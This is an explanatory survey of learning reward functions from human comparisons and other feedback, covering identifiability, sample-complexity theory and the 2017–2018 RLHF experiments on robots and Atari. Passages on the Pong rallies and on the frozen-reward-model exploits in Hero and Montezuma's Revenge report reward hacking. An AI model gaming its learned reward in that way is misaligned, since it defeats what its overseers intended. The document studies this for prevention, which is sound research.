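Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the probabilities unchanged. The standard method sets β to 1, so the scale of the rewards depends on the judge's consistency, and the same task yields larger rewards from a careful judge than from a careless one. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) shows that when noise can vary between language-model answers, comparisons determine neither the level of the reward nor the common scale of reward and noise. Judgements of whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds are enough to determine both. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds that when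 there are several judges of unknown reliability, linked comparisons determine differences in return only up to a common multiple. This multiple can be negative if some judges may be answering backwards, because reversing the sign of every reward and every judge's reliability leaves the predictions unchanged.

If the judge never errs, the learned rewards can keep growing during training. Once the model ranks all her pairs correctly, scaling up the rewards always lowers the training loss further, so only a limit on the network's weights or an early end to training stops the growth. Her answers also contain less information than those of a judge who sometimes errs. Knox and colleagues imagine a safe action worth 0 and a gamble that either wins some amount or loses 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking only if the win exceeds 10. A perfect judge ranks the win above the safe result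 and the safe result above the loss whether the win is 9 or 11, so her answers can't show which action is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the difference and does reveal it. But with β at 1, a judge would mistakenly prefer the safe result to the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the win is 9 and once in 60,000 if it is 11, and nobody could collect enough answers to tell the two apart.

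*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly how much of the reward remains undetermined with unlimited answers and a known β. If the person compares pieces of every length, down to single steps, her answers determine the reward of every step that can occur. If she compares only whole runs from the start, they determine it only up to potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each step from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state that is zero at terminal states and equal at all starting states. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for the starting state's term, which is the same for every run and so doesn't affect her comparisons.

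Without discounting, for instance, a three-step path to a goal may earn 0, 0 and 1, or one third at each step with a penalty of one third for each step back. No comparison of complete runs can distinguish these rewards. The ambiguity is mild for the agent because potential shaping never changes which policies are best, though rewards at every step are usually easier to learn from than a single reward at the end. All these results assume a judge who follows the formula exactly, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real data seldom match such assumptions.

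Because the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, Christiano and colleagues normalise the learned rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before the agent trains on them. The spread does not affect which policy is best, but it affects the size of the learning algorithm's updates and the reward's weight relative to any other term in the objective. If the scale drifted each time the model was refitted, settings that worked in one round might fail in the next. Setting the mean to zero is only one way to choose the constant c, and it cannot recover the correct value for tasks in which runs end early.

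### How learning theory measures the cost

Even when comparisons can identify a good enough reward, the learner may need many of them. Theorists study how the number of runs needed grows with the number of steps in a run, H, the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A. They write Õ for an upper bound that ignores constants and logarithmic factors, and Ω for a lower bound, which no method can beat on the hardest problems of the kind being studied.

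Many results are about regret. In learning theory, this is the total shortfall, over the whole course of learning, between the policies a learner tried and the best policy. Knox and colleagues also use the word for segment regret, which is how far one piece of behaviour falls short of the best possible behaviour from the same start. A learner's regret can be low even if people never judge behaviour by segment regret, and the guarantees below all assume that people judge by scores or returns.

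### Learning online from comparisons

*Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced one of the first algorithms of this kind with a theoretical analysis. The algorithm keeps one probability distribution over the environment's dynamics and another over the utility of each state and action. In each round it draws two samples from both distributions, runs the best policy for each sample, and receives a preference between the two runs. The distribution over dynamics is easy to update because the algorithm observes every transition. Updating the distribution over utilities is much harder because the algorithm has to infer from a preference between whole runs how much each step contributed, which is the credit assignment problem.

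Pacchiano, Saha and Lee (2021), in *Dueling RL*, avoid part of this difficulty by not requiring a reward for each step. They describe a whole run τ by d features, φ(τ), which the learner knows how to compute, and give it the score s(τ) = φ(τ)·w, where the weights w are unknown. The features may depend on the order of events, so the score need not be a sum over steps, and the best policy may have to remember what happened earlier. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, limits on the size of the features and weights, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model. If the learner runs policies π¹ₜ and π²ₜ in round t, its regret after T rounds is

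R_T = Σₜ [s(π*) − ½(s(π¹ₜ) + s(π²ₜ))]

where π* is the best policy and s(π) is a policy's average score. The algorithm keeps every policy that could still be the best given the answers so far. From these it runs the two whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier comparisons have left uncertain. If the learner already knows how actions change the state,

R_T = Õ(d√T)

The average shortfall per round therefore falls in proportion to d/√T, and halving it takes four times as many comparisons. Known lower bounds for simpler linear problems also grow as d√T, so the dependence on d and T is close to the best possible. The abstract, including the one that Saha, Pacchiano and Lee (2023), in *Dueling RL*, published at a conference, gives a weaker bound with an extra factor of S·H, which the theorem doesn't need. If the learner must also discover how actions change the state, the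 theorem adds terms that grow with S, A and H:

R_T = Õ(κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT))

The factor κ is the largest value of one divided by the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, and the bound for known dynamics treats it as a constant. The curve is nearly flat when one run is much better than the other, because the answer is then almost certain and the learner gains little from it. If scores can reach 10, κ is about 22,000. The bound may therefore be very large for long runs whose scores differ widely, even if it looks modest in T and d. The work does not determine how much faster a learner could learn with step rewards, and it leaves open the fundamental limits of learning from comparisons.

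Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, call that algorithm computationally infeasible because of how its demands grow with the state space. They also judge the learner by its final policy rather than by its runs during training, since the final policy is what matters when a system is trained first and then deployed. Their measure, simple regret, is the expected difference in return between the best policy and the policy the learner finally chooses.

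Their learner begins with N recorded comparisons and then makes K more online, using the same idea of drawing two guesses and running the best policy for each. It assumes finite states and actions, a reward that is linear in known features of each step, and prior distributions over the reward and the dynamics. Every state must be reachable at every step, including under the best policy. The judge has two kinds of competence: β, for how firmly she follows her own scores, and λ, for how closely those scores match the true reward. With high probability, and for fixed N,

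simple regret = Õ(√(S²AH³/K))

A further factor shrinks exponentially as N grows, and faster for a more competent judge. This part of the theorem looks too strong. With 100 recorded comparisons and a 10% limit on the judge's error rate, the factor is about 0.0001 regardless of the number of states, but a hundred pairs of runs cannot show much about a world with a million states. Agnihotri and colleagues also remark that recordings with poor coverage should weaken the guarantee. The dependence on K is safer to rely on. In simulations on two small standard tasks, their practical version improved with more recorded comparisons and a better judge. The theorem does not include a comparison with step rewards.

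### The price of one label per run

The clearest measurement of that difference comes from offline learning, which involves no exploration. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) consider n recorded runs in which each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1. Each run has one label between 0 and H, which may be noisy but on average equals the run's true return.

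The analysis needs three conditions. The set of reward functions the learner considers must include the true one. The learner's value functions, which predict the return still to come, must be able to represent the true values and the result of a one-step lookahead under any candidate reward. The recordings must also cover what the best policy does. The coverage number C is the largest ratio, across all states, actions and steps, between how often the best policy takes that action in that state at that step and how often the recordings do.

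The algorithm, OPAC, is pessimistic. It looks for rewards and values that fit the labels but give its current policy a low estimate compared with the recorded behaviour, then improves the policy against that estimate, and repeats. If the conditions hold exactly, its final policy falls short of the best by at most

Õ(H²√(C/n))

so about H⁴C/ε² runs are enough to come within ε of the best return. Ren and Xie also prove that no method can do better on the hardest problems, apart from logarithms. Their lower bound of Ω(H⁴/ε²) already holds for a chain with one state at each step, two actions, no randomness in the transitions and C at most 2. A rough calculation shows where the H⁴ comes from. A label between 0 and H can be off by an amount of order H, so n labels locate each step's reward to within about H/√n. Over H steps, such errors can add up to H²/√n.

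With a reward at every step, the corresponding lower bound is Ω(H³/ε²). Ren and Xie conclude that having only a single label per run adds a factor of H, which for a 1,000-step walk could mean a thousand times as many runs in the worst case. With comparisons instead of numerical labels, the leading term is the same except that it is multiplied by constants that depend on the comparison model over all returns from 0 to H. If these constants behave like κ in *Dueling RL*, they could become very large when runs are long.

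Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner that explores. They make comparable assumptions about the candidate rewards and values. Instead of coverage by recordings they use coverability, C_cov, which is small if a single spread of states and actions can roughly cover the behaviour of every policy the learner might try. With d for the complexity of the candidate functions, their algorithm comes within ε of the best policy after

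Õ(C_cov·d·H³/ε²)

runs with one numerical outcome each. The same bound holds for comparisons, up to a constant that depends on β. It exceeds the bound for a leading method with step rewards by a factor of about H. (The H³ and Ren and Xie's H⁴ are not directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues scale the return of a whole run to lie between 0 and 1. In those units H⁴ would become H².)

Their algorithm gathers evidence about particular steps by changing policies partway through a run. For each step h, it follows the policy under test for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy after that. In the version that uses comparisons, the judge compares this run with one that follows the reference policy throughout. Differences between the verdicts for different values of h show how much each stretch of the tested policy's behaviour contributed.

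The algorithm also fits the reward and the value function together, choosing the pair with the highest predicted return among those consistent with the data. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and then using it to guide exploration can fail completely. A wrong reward may keep the agent in a region where nothing it does reveals the error, no matter how many runs it makes. The standard recipe also fits its reward separately, so more comparisons alone will not guarantee a good policy if the agent never produces the runs that would correct the reward model.

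When actions have fixed consequences, the reward of a step equals the value before it minus the value after it. The learner can then fit the value function directly by requiring these differences to add up to the observed outcome. This approach needs neither a separate reward model nor the look-ahead condition, but its bound grows as H⁴.

### When feedback at the end is exponentially worse

A factor of H is large but manageable, whereas in some problems learning from only the total is far harder, even when runs are very short. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows the dynamics and the reward has a simple form with d unknown parameters. With a reward after each step, Õ(d²/ε²) runs are enough. With only the total, any method that comes within 0.1 of the best policy at least three times out of four needs a number of runs that grows exponentially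 with d.

The difficulty is the same as in the ReLU bandit, where nearly every choice gives zero reward and only choices close to one hidden direction give more. The number of directions to try grows exponentially with d. The direction is easy to find from separate rewards for the two steps but hard to find from their sum. This exponential growth is consistent with the earlier bound because that bound includes the coverability C_cov, which can itself be exponential in d.

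Ren and Xie find another exponential gap when a run's outcome is not a sum. In their all-success problem each step either succeeds or fails, and the run counts as 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise:

R(τ) = r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

Learning from one verdict per trajectory can be like finding the combination to a lock with H binary digits, one for each step. A single recorded run would reveal the combination if it showed whether each digit was right. When the recordings show only whether the lock opened, random attempts almost always give 0, and each failure rules out only one combination. Ren and Xie prove that with n recorded runs the expected shortfall on the hardest lock is at least ¼(1 − n·2^(1−H)). For 30 steps, bringing the shortfall below one eighth takes more than 250 million runs, even though the recordings try both digits equally often at every position.

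A person who rejects every walk that contains a fall judges by this kind of rule. Her verdicts would be useful once most walks succeed, but nearly worthless while every walk contains a fall. Some rules between sums and products are still learnable. For one class of them, Ren and Xie recover a bound polynomial in H under two conditions. Different step rewards must lead to clearly different outcomes on the recorded runs, and these differences must remain when the learner works backwards from later steps to earlier ones.

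## What did the 2017 deep learning method do, and what did it find?

The recipe in the previous section was part of a larger system that Christiano and colleagues built at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind. They wanted people without technical training to be able to teach tasks they could recognise but not demonstrate.

### Three processes at once

The system splits learning into three processes that run in parallel. The first trains the agent on the predicted rewards. The second cuts short clips from the agent's trajectories and shows them to a person in pairs. The third refits the reward network with the Bradley–Terry loss and sends the new parameters to the agent.

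The reward keeps changing, so the researchers chose policy gradient methods, which had worked well with changing rewards before. These methods adjust the policy's parameters in small steps to increase the expected return. The researchers also added a bonus for varied actions so that the agent would keep exploring while the reward was still poor.

The clips last 1.5 seconds (15 to 60 time steps) in the robot tasks and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) in the video games.

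The reward comes from an ensemble of three networks. The system trains each one on its own random resample of the answers, in which some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. It then normalises their outputs and averages them. It also sets aside about 37% of the answers to check for overfitting, and penalises large weights more heavily if the networks do much worse on those answers than on the rest. It assumes that the person answers at random 10% of the time.

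The ensemble also helps choose which pairs of clips to show the person. The system draws ten times as many pairs as it needs and keeps those on which the networks' predictions vary most. If the three networks give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the person will see that pair before one for which all three predict 50%, because the second pair may be a tie. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as Akrour and colleagues had tried to do in APRIL.

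The system asks people to compare clips most often at the beginning of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy. After T frames of training, the rate of comparisons is proportional to 2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000), so it halves by frame 2,000,000. The games start with 500 comparisons and use the same formula with 5,000,000 in place of 2,000,000. The early comparisons give the agent a usable reward to start with, and the later ones correct it when the agent reaches situations that no earlier clip showed. In the games, the reward networks train on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which stops old clips from outweighing new ones.

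The benchmark *B-Pref* (2021) later included a reimplementation of this method called PrefPPO.

### Hiding the end of an episode

An episode is one run of a task. If it ends when the robot falls, the ending reveals part of the goal, as the previous section explained. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for this with two tiny tasks, one where it is best to end the episode early and one where it is best to prolong it. An algorithm with a built-in bias toward shorter or longer episodes does well on one task and badly on the other.

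Christiano and colleagues therefore removed such endings. A robot that fell stayed in the simulation, and its true reward included a penalty for falling, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons. The games still restarted after a loss, but the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so the game appeared continuous to it. The researchers also blacked out the score on the screen, because a network could have learned to read the reward from it.

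They also removed the penalty for large torques from the true reward in the robot tasks, because a person watching a clip can't see torque. This made the comparison with human judges fairer, but it means the experiments don't show how well the method works when something important is invisible in the clips.

### Results on simulated robots

The eight robot tasks ranged from balancing a pendulum to making a four-legged "ant" walk. For each task, the researchers trained one agent with 700 human comparisons. They trained other agents with 350, 700 or 1,400 comparisons from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes, and others on the true reward. They averaged five runs for each of these four conditions.

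Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the human answers, taking three to five seconds for each. An author gave the answers for two tasks because time was short. The contractors received instructions to pick the clip in which "better things happen", along with an explanation of what counted as better for each robot. The experiments therefore tested how well people could apply a stated criterion, not whether the method could discover what they wanted.

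With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true reward on all eight tasks, although its progress was less stable. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did slightly better than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because it gave credit to any behaviour that usually led to success.

Human answers ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did clearly better. The instructions for that task put standing upright first and speed second, and learning in that order turned out to be useful. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. The researchers wrote the instructions, so they deserve some of the credit for this result. A simulated teacher with the same priorities might have done as well.

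### Results on Atari games

The seven games were harder. The human judges gave 5,500 comparisons per game, again for a single run, while the other results average three runs. The clips they compared contain 275,000 steps, so the judges saw only about half a percent of the 50 million steps in a training run.

With a simulated teacher, the method performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong, even with only 3,300 comparisons. In Seaquest and Qbert it got near that level more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a good deal but never matched that level.

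Human judges usually did as well as the simulated teacher or slightly worse, and often about as well as the teacher did with 40% fewer comparisons. Christiano and colleagues suggest that humans may have done worse because they made mistakes, because contractors working on the same run disagreed, or because answers arrived in bursts, so that too many concerned one stage of training.

The exception was Enduro, a racing game in which the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so it learned little from the true score and no more from a simulated teacher that followed the score. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the agent could start learning before it first overtook one. Trained on their answers, it outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score. A different algorithm, DQN, could reach a similar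 level from the score alone, so the contractors' answers mainly made up for the first algorithm's weak exploration.

In Qbert, where the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level. The researchers suspect that short clips of this game are confusing and hard to judge. In *Learning through human feedback*, a post for general readers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write that the method "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout. The original account of Breakout is less harsh.

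Each task had only one human run, so luck could account for some of these differences. On one robot, the agent's progress was irregular because one contractor did not follow the planned schedule. *Reproduction of OpenAI and DeepMind's Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a software project, provides some independent support for the method. It trained an agent to play Pong from simulated comparisons, and used human comparisons to train an Enduro agent to stay alongside other cars.

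### Teaching a backflip

Christiano and colleagues introduced that version of Enduro as one of three tasks without a ready-made reward. It took about 1,300 comparisons. They used 800 to teach a two-legged running robot to move forward on one leg. In the best known of the three tasks, the backflip, a one-legged hopping robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

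OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) adds that the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours in the meantime. For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick, and it produced a less elegant backflip. This evidence is informal, since the researchers both gave the feedback and judged the result. But it shows the method on the kind of task it was meant for, where the goal is easy to see but awkward to write down.

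### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the design one at a time to find out which were responsible for the results. All these tests used simulated teachers, with 700 comparisons for the robots and about 5,000 for the games.

Choosing pairs by how much the networks disagreed about them did not reliably help. In some tasks the agent did better with pairs picked at random. Three networks may be too few to measure uncertainty well, and a pair they disagree on may not matter for the policy.

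In another test, the teacher revealed the exact sum of true rewards in each clip, and the network learned to predict that number. On the robots, this worked much worse than comparing two clips, even though an exact total contains more information than a comparison. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which makes the numbers hard to fit, while a comparison smooths out differences in scale. In the games, where they had already limited every reward to between −1 and 1, neither method was consistently better. They also report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores, but this test could not measure that because a program supplied the numbers.

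The most damaging change was to collect all the answers at the start of training. The reward network was then trained only on the agent's early behaviour, and captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. Leike and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that nobody has given feedback on, and the network may overrate them. If people keep giving feedback during training, they see the rallies and can mark them down.

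### How long a clip should be

The researchers also tried replacing clips with single frames on the robot tasks, but they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. In general, Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips taught the system more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, judges spent most of their time working out what was going on. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip, so the researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which this was true.

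Later studies have varied segment length more systematically, though with simulated judges. Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps. Longer segments improved reward learning greatly in one experiment, slightly in others and not at all in another.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, derive a limit on the useful length. Their method trains a policy directly from comparisons of segments, without a reward model. They assume that a judge adds up the rewards she sees in a segment and then guesses how well the agent will do afterwards, with an error of at most ν. Suppose she watches N steps in total, cut into segments of L steps. With probability 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good the policy's segments are is at most

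(1 / (1 − γ)) √(L ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) ν

where γ is the discount factor. The first term grows with L, because longer segments mean fewer of them. The second shrinks, because the judge's guess concerns a more distant future and so counts for less. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 20 doubles the first term and reduces the second by about 14%. That is worthwhile only if N is large enough to keep the first term small, so the best length should increase with the feedback budget.

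In a test on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, Assmus and colleagues compared clip lengths from 5 to 40 steps at six budgets, averaging over 4,000 runs. The best length rose steadily with the budget. However, a program judged the clips, and the budget counts only the steps watched. It leaves out the time a person needs to get oriented in each new clip, which is a reason to make clips for human judges somewhat longer than this analysis suggests.

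### Many short questions or a few long ones

Akrour's group had asked for at most a few dozen comparisons, but each was between whole runs of up to 30,000 steps. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons using less than ten times as much human time.

For both figures to hold, a comparison of whole runs must take more than ten times as long as a comparison of clips, or more than 30 to 50 seconds. That is plausible for long runs, but it is an estimate, because a program gave most of the answers in the earlier experiments and nobody timed them. The figures also can't show that short clips are more efficient in themselves, because the tasks and reward models differed too. However, Akrour and colleagues had already noted that their own long demonstrations made ranking errors more likely.

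The researchers estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 in computing, and that five hours of human answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further would bring diminishing returns. But Leike and colleagues, who had also worked on the original paper, wrote that the method would need fewer comparisons before it could suit real-world problems.

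### Adding demonstrations

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, addressed two weaknesses of the method. An agent that explores badly never produces clips worth comparing, and even a diligent judge supplies only a few hundred bits of information an hour. They therefore had an expert game tester play three to nine episodes of each of nine games, and the agent learned to imitate these demonstrations before it received any comparisons. In some experiments the system also generated extra comparisons automatically by assuming that any clip from a demonstration was better than a clip of the agent's early play.

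The researchers kept the 2017 reward network but dropped the ensemble, because choosing questions by disagreement had again worked no better than choosing at random. They also replaced the policy gradient algorithm with a version of DQN, which learns to predict the return from each action. Agents trained for 50 million steps with 6,800 comparisons, or half, a quarter or a sixth as many. A simulated teacher gave most of the answers, but contractors gave them in some runs.

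Even with only about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long exploration before any points appear, the agent made no progress with comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. They did not help in Enduro, where the tester averaged only 641 points and the agent could do better without imitating the tester.

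The scores below, which Ibarz and colleagues compiled, all come from agents with simulated teachers, apart from the last column.

| Game | Comparisons only, Christiano and colleagues (5,500) | Comparisons only, Ibarz and colleagues (6,800) | Demonstrations and comparisons (6,800) | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
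| Enduro | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Pong | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Qbert | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |
| Hero | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Private Eye | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |

The two columns for comparisons alone differ by large factors, each with the higher score in some games, although the reward learning was nearly the same. The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm evidently mattered a lot, so a poor score doesn't necessarily mean that the system learned the wrong reward from the comparisons. In the last two columns, the true reward still led to higher scores in seven of the nine games. The true reward was also available at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the steps.

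Seaquest has the widest gap, partly because the episode endings were hidden. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and running out ends the game. The agent saw only a small penalty for this, which it more than made up for by staying under water and shooting for longer. The comparisons also didn't show how much more the game awards for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

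Contractors did about as well as the simulated teacher in most games, better in BeamRider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. They answered wrongly 5% to 10% of the time, but when the researchers gave the simulated teacher similar error rates, performance fell much only in Montezuma's Revenge. A bigger problem was that contractors tried to help by rewarding progress towards the goal. In Pong and Breakout they favoured hitting the ball over scoring, so the agent sometimes dropped the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. In 2017 the same tendency to reward progress had helped on the ant and in Enduro. Whether it helps seems to depend on whether the behaviour people encourage leads to the goal or can replace it.

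Ibarz and colleagues also looked for reward hacking. They froze the reward network from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than one whose reward model had learned alongside it, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward rose while the actual score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes such as rewards the network assigned at slightly the wrong moment.

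With continuing feedback, the researchers saw only temporary episodes of this kind, mostly when the answers contained many errors. Once an exploit became common, it appeared in the clips, and the teacher marked it down in the next answers. The researchers concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevented reward hacking in these games. But this correction requires a teacher who recognises the exploit. A simulated teacher always does, because it reads the true score, while the contractors in Pong had themselves taught the agent to value easy hits.

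## What kinds of feedback can people give, and how do they compare?

In the 2017 and 2018 experiments, people only judged which of two clips was better, except for the game tester who recorded demonstrations. People can also grade a single clip, rank many clips, perform the task themselves, push a robot's arm aside or describe what they want. These kinds of feedback differ in how much they reveal about the reward and how much work they take, and a method has to interpret each one differently.

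### Feedback as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a common account of most kinds of feedback. The person picks an option c from a set C, and every option stands for some behaviour of the robot. The rule that links options to behaviour is the grounding, ψ. The person tends to pick options whose behaviour earns a high reward:

P(c) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′))), with the sum over all options c′ in C

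Here r is the total reward of a trajectory and β measures how consistently the person chooses. If an option stands for several possible trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

In a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories the person is shown, each stands for itself, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, and the set contains every trajectory she could have performed. In a correction, she pushes the robot's arm while it moves. The set contains every push she could have given, and each push stands for the robot's original path, bent smoothly to pass through the position the push moves the arm to. If she switches the robot off, she prefers its path so far, followed by standing still, to the path it would have taken. An instruction such as "Do not go over the water" stands for all the trajectories that obey it.

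What a robot can learn from a person's choice depends on the alternatives she had. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to cross a room with a rug. If the person compares two paths that both reach the goal, the robot may learn that she wants it to stay off the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. If she demonstrates the better path instead, the robot learns about both, because many of the paths she could have shown don't reach the goal. However, the robot has to guess what the alternatives were. A person steering it with a clumsy joystick can't produce every trajectory, and if the robot assumes she can, it will mistake her wobbles for preferences.

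Ratings fit this account less easily. When the only ratings are approval and disapproval, Jeon and colleagues treat disapproval as a choice of the trajectory the person expected over the one she saw. But a grade of 2 out of 5 doesn't correspond to any particular behaviour, so methods that use several grades need a different model of the person.

The table lists the main kinds of feedback with a loss that methods use for each.

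| Feedback | What the person does | What the learner finds out | Typical loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picks the better of two segments, calls them equal or skips the pair | Which segment has the higher return | Cross-entropy under the Bradley–Terry model |
| Graded comparison | Moves a slider between two trajectories | Roughly how much better one is | Negative log-likelihood of the slider position |
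| Numerical score | Gives one trajectory a number | Its return on the person's own scale | Squared error |
| Rating | Puts one segment in one of a few grades | The range its return falls in | Cross-entropy over grades, or squared error between ranks and grades |
| Ranked list | Compares each new segment with some that she has already ranked | The order of all segments in the list | Cross-entropy over all pairs in the list |
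| Correction | Improves on what the agent did | That the new version is better than the old | Cross-entropy for that pair |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | That this trajectory beats the alternatives | Cross-entropy against other behaviour |
| Description | States how good a certain kind of situation is | The reward of steps of that kind | Squared error |

### How much better is one than the other?

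*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) points out that people become less consistent when they have to choose between two options they like equally. Letting them report a tie avoids this. Unlike a skipped pair, a tie also gives the learner information, because the loss pulls the two predicted returns together.

Ties still don't show how strong a preference is. Wilde and colleagues therefore replaced the buttons with a slider that runs from −1, a strong preference for trajectory Q, to 1, a strong preference for trajectory P. They assume that the person aims for the position

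x = (r(P) − r(Q)) / (αδ), cut off at −1 and 1

where δ is the largest difference in reward between any two trajectories, and α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how soon she moves the slider all the way. If δ is 10 and α is 0.5, she moves it all the way for any difference of 5 or more, and to 0.4 for a difference of 2. The learner doesn't know α or δ, so it estimates them along with the weights of a linear reward.

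If the person made no errors, simply choosing P would rule out every set of weights that scores Q higher. A slider position of 0.4 would rule out far more, because the weights would have to make the difference exactly 0.4αδ. To allow for errors, the model adds normally distributed noise to x and rounds the result to the nearest step on the slider. With steps of size 1, the slider offers only "P", "Q" and "equal", so an ordinary comparison with ties is a special case.

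In a simulated driving task with ten features, the slider beat ordinary comparisons that allowed ties, however the learner chose its questions. After 20 questions chosen to be informative, the cosine similarity between the learned and true weights was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it. The driving improved less, from 97% to 100% of the best possible reward. A planner can often find the best trajectory even when the weights are slightly wrong.

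Wilde and colleagues then ran two studies, with 18 and 14 people, in which participants taught a robot how they wanted it to serve a drink. Each method used ten questions. Rewards learned from the slider better predicted people's answers to ten further questions, but in the main analysis those answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider. Participants did not rate the resulting behaviour significantly higher or find the slider more expressive, and they found ordinary comparisons with ties slightly easier. Their slider positions were also noisy. After pilot trials, the researchers assumed a standard deviation of 0.35 for this noise, compared with 0.1 in the simulations, and they suspect that their model of the person is inaccurate.

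### Scores and ratings

Someone comparing two terrible clips can call them equal, but she can't tell the learner that both are terrible, even with a slider that shows how much better one is than the other. She can tell it that by judging each clip separately.

One kind of feedback is a numerical score for each run. In *Active Reward Learning*, by Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), a robot learned to grasp objects while an expert judged only some of its attempts, chosen based on the policy's progress. In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives both a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. They tested several rules for choosing which attempts to ask about, including a new one based on how much the policy is expected to change. The learned reward also worked for a similar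 grasping task.

When the reward model is a neural network, the simplest loss for scores is the squared difference between the person's score and the sum of the predicted step rewards. Comparisons of equally long segments leave undetermined a constant that can be added to every step's reward. Scores determine this constant, but its value depends on the scoring scale. Scores from 1 to 10 favour long runs, while scores from −10 to −1 favour short ones. The loss also requires the network to match the size of every score, and in 2017 Christiano and colleagues found that this approach worked worse than learning from comparisons in tasks with simulated robots.

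White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid matching numbers by treating ratings as categories. The person puts each segment in one of n grades, such as bad, neutral and good. The method adds up the predicted rewards in each segment and rescales these sums so that the lowest among the rated segments is 0 and the highest is 1. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide this range into one interval per grade. The predicted probability that a segment with rescaled return x receives grade i is

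Q(i) = exp(−k(x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(x − Bⱼ)(x − Bⱼ₊₁))

where a larger k means a more consistent judge. The product (x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁) is negative only if x lies between the two boundaries, so the grade for that interval is the most likely one. The loss is −ln Q for the grade the person gave.

Suppose the grades are "bad", "neutral" and "good", with boundaries at 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1, and k is 30. A segment with x = 0.5 then has an 87% chance of being rated "neutral", 11% "good" and 2% "bad". The loss is 0.14 if the person rates it "neutral" and 3.7 if she rates it "bad", in which case training lowers the segment's predicted rewards.

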